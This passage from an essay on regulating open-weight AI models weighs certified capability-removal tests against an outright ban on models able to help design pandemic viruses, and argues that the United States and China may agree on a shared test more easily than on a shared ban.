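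The rule would also cover only the capabilities a regulator had thought to name. Moonshot did not set out to teach its model hacking, and another developer could publish a model with a dangerous skill nobody had tested for.

This argument is hard to answer for the most dangerous capabilities. A regulator could set a second, higher limit on what a model could do before removal, and forbid publishing any model that exceeded it, regardless of the test results. This would make sense for a model that could help design a new pandemic virus, because even a small chance of someone restoring that capability would be unacceptable, whether or not the removal was certified.

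A limit like that would need support from both the United States and China to work for long. Uren reports that both governments have signaled they want to rein in open-weight models, but the American measures he describes are meant to protect investment in American AI. The two countries may agree more easily on a common test than on a common ban, since a test wouldn't require either to give up open weights. The Chinese developer Z.ai has already helped write a framework that calls for such tests.
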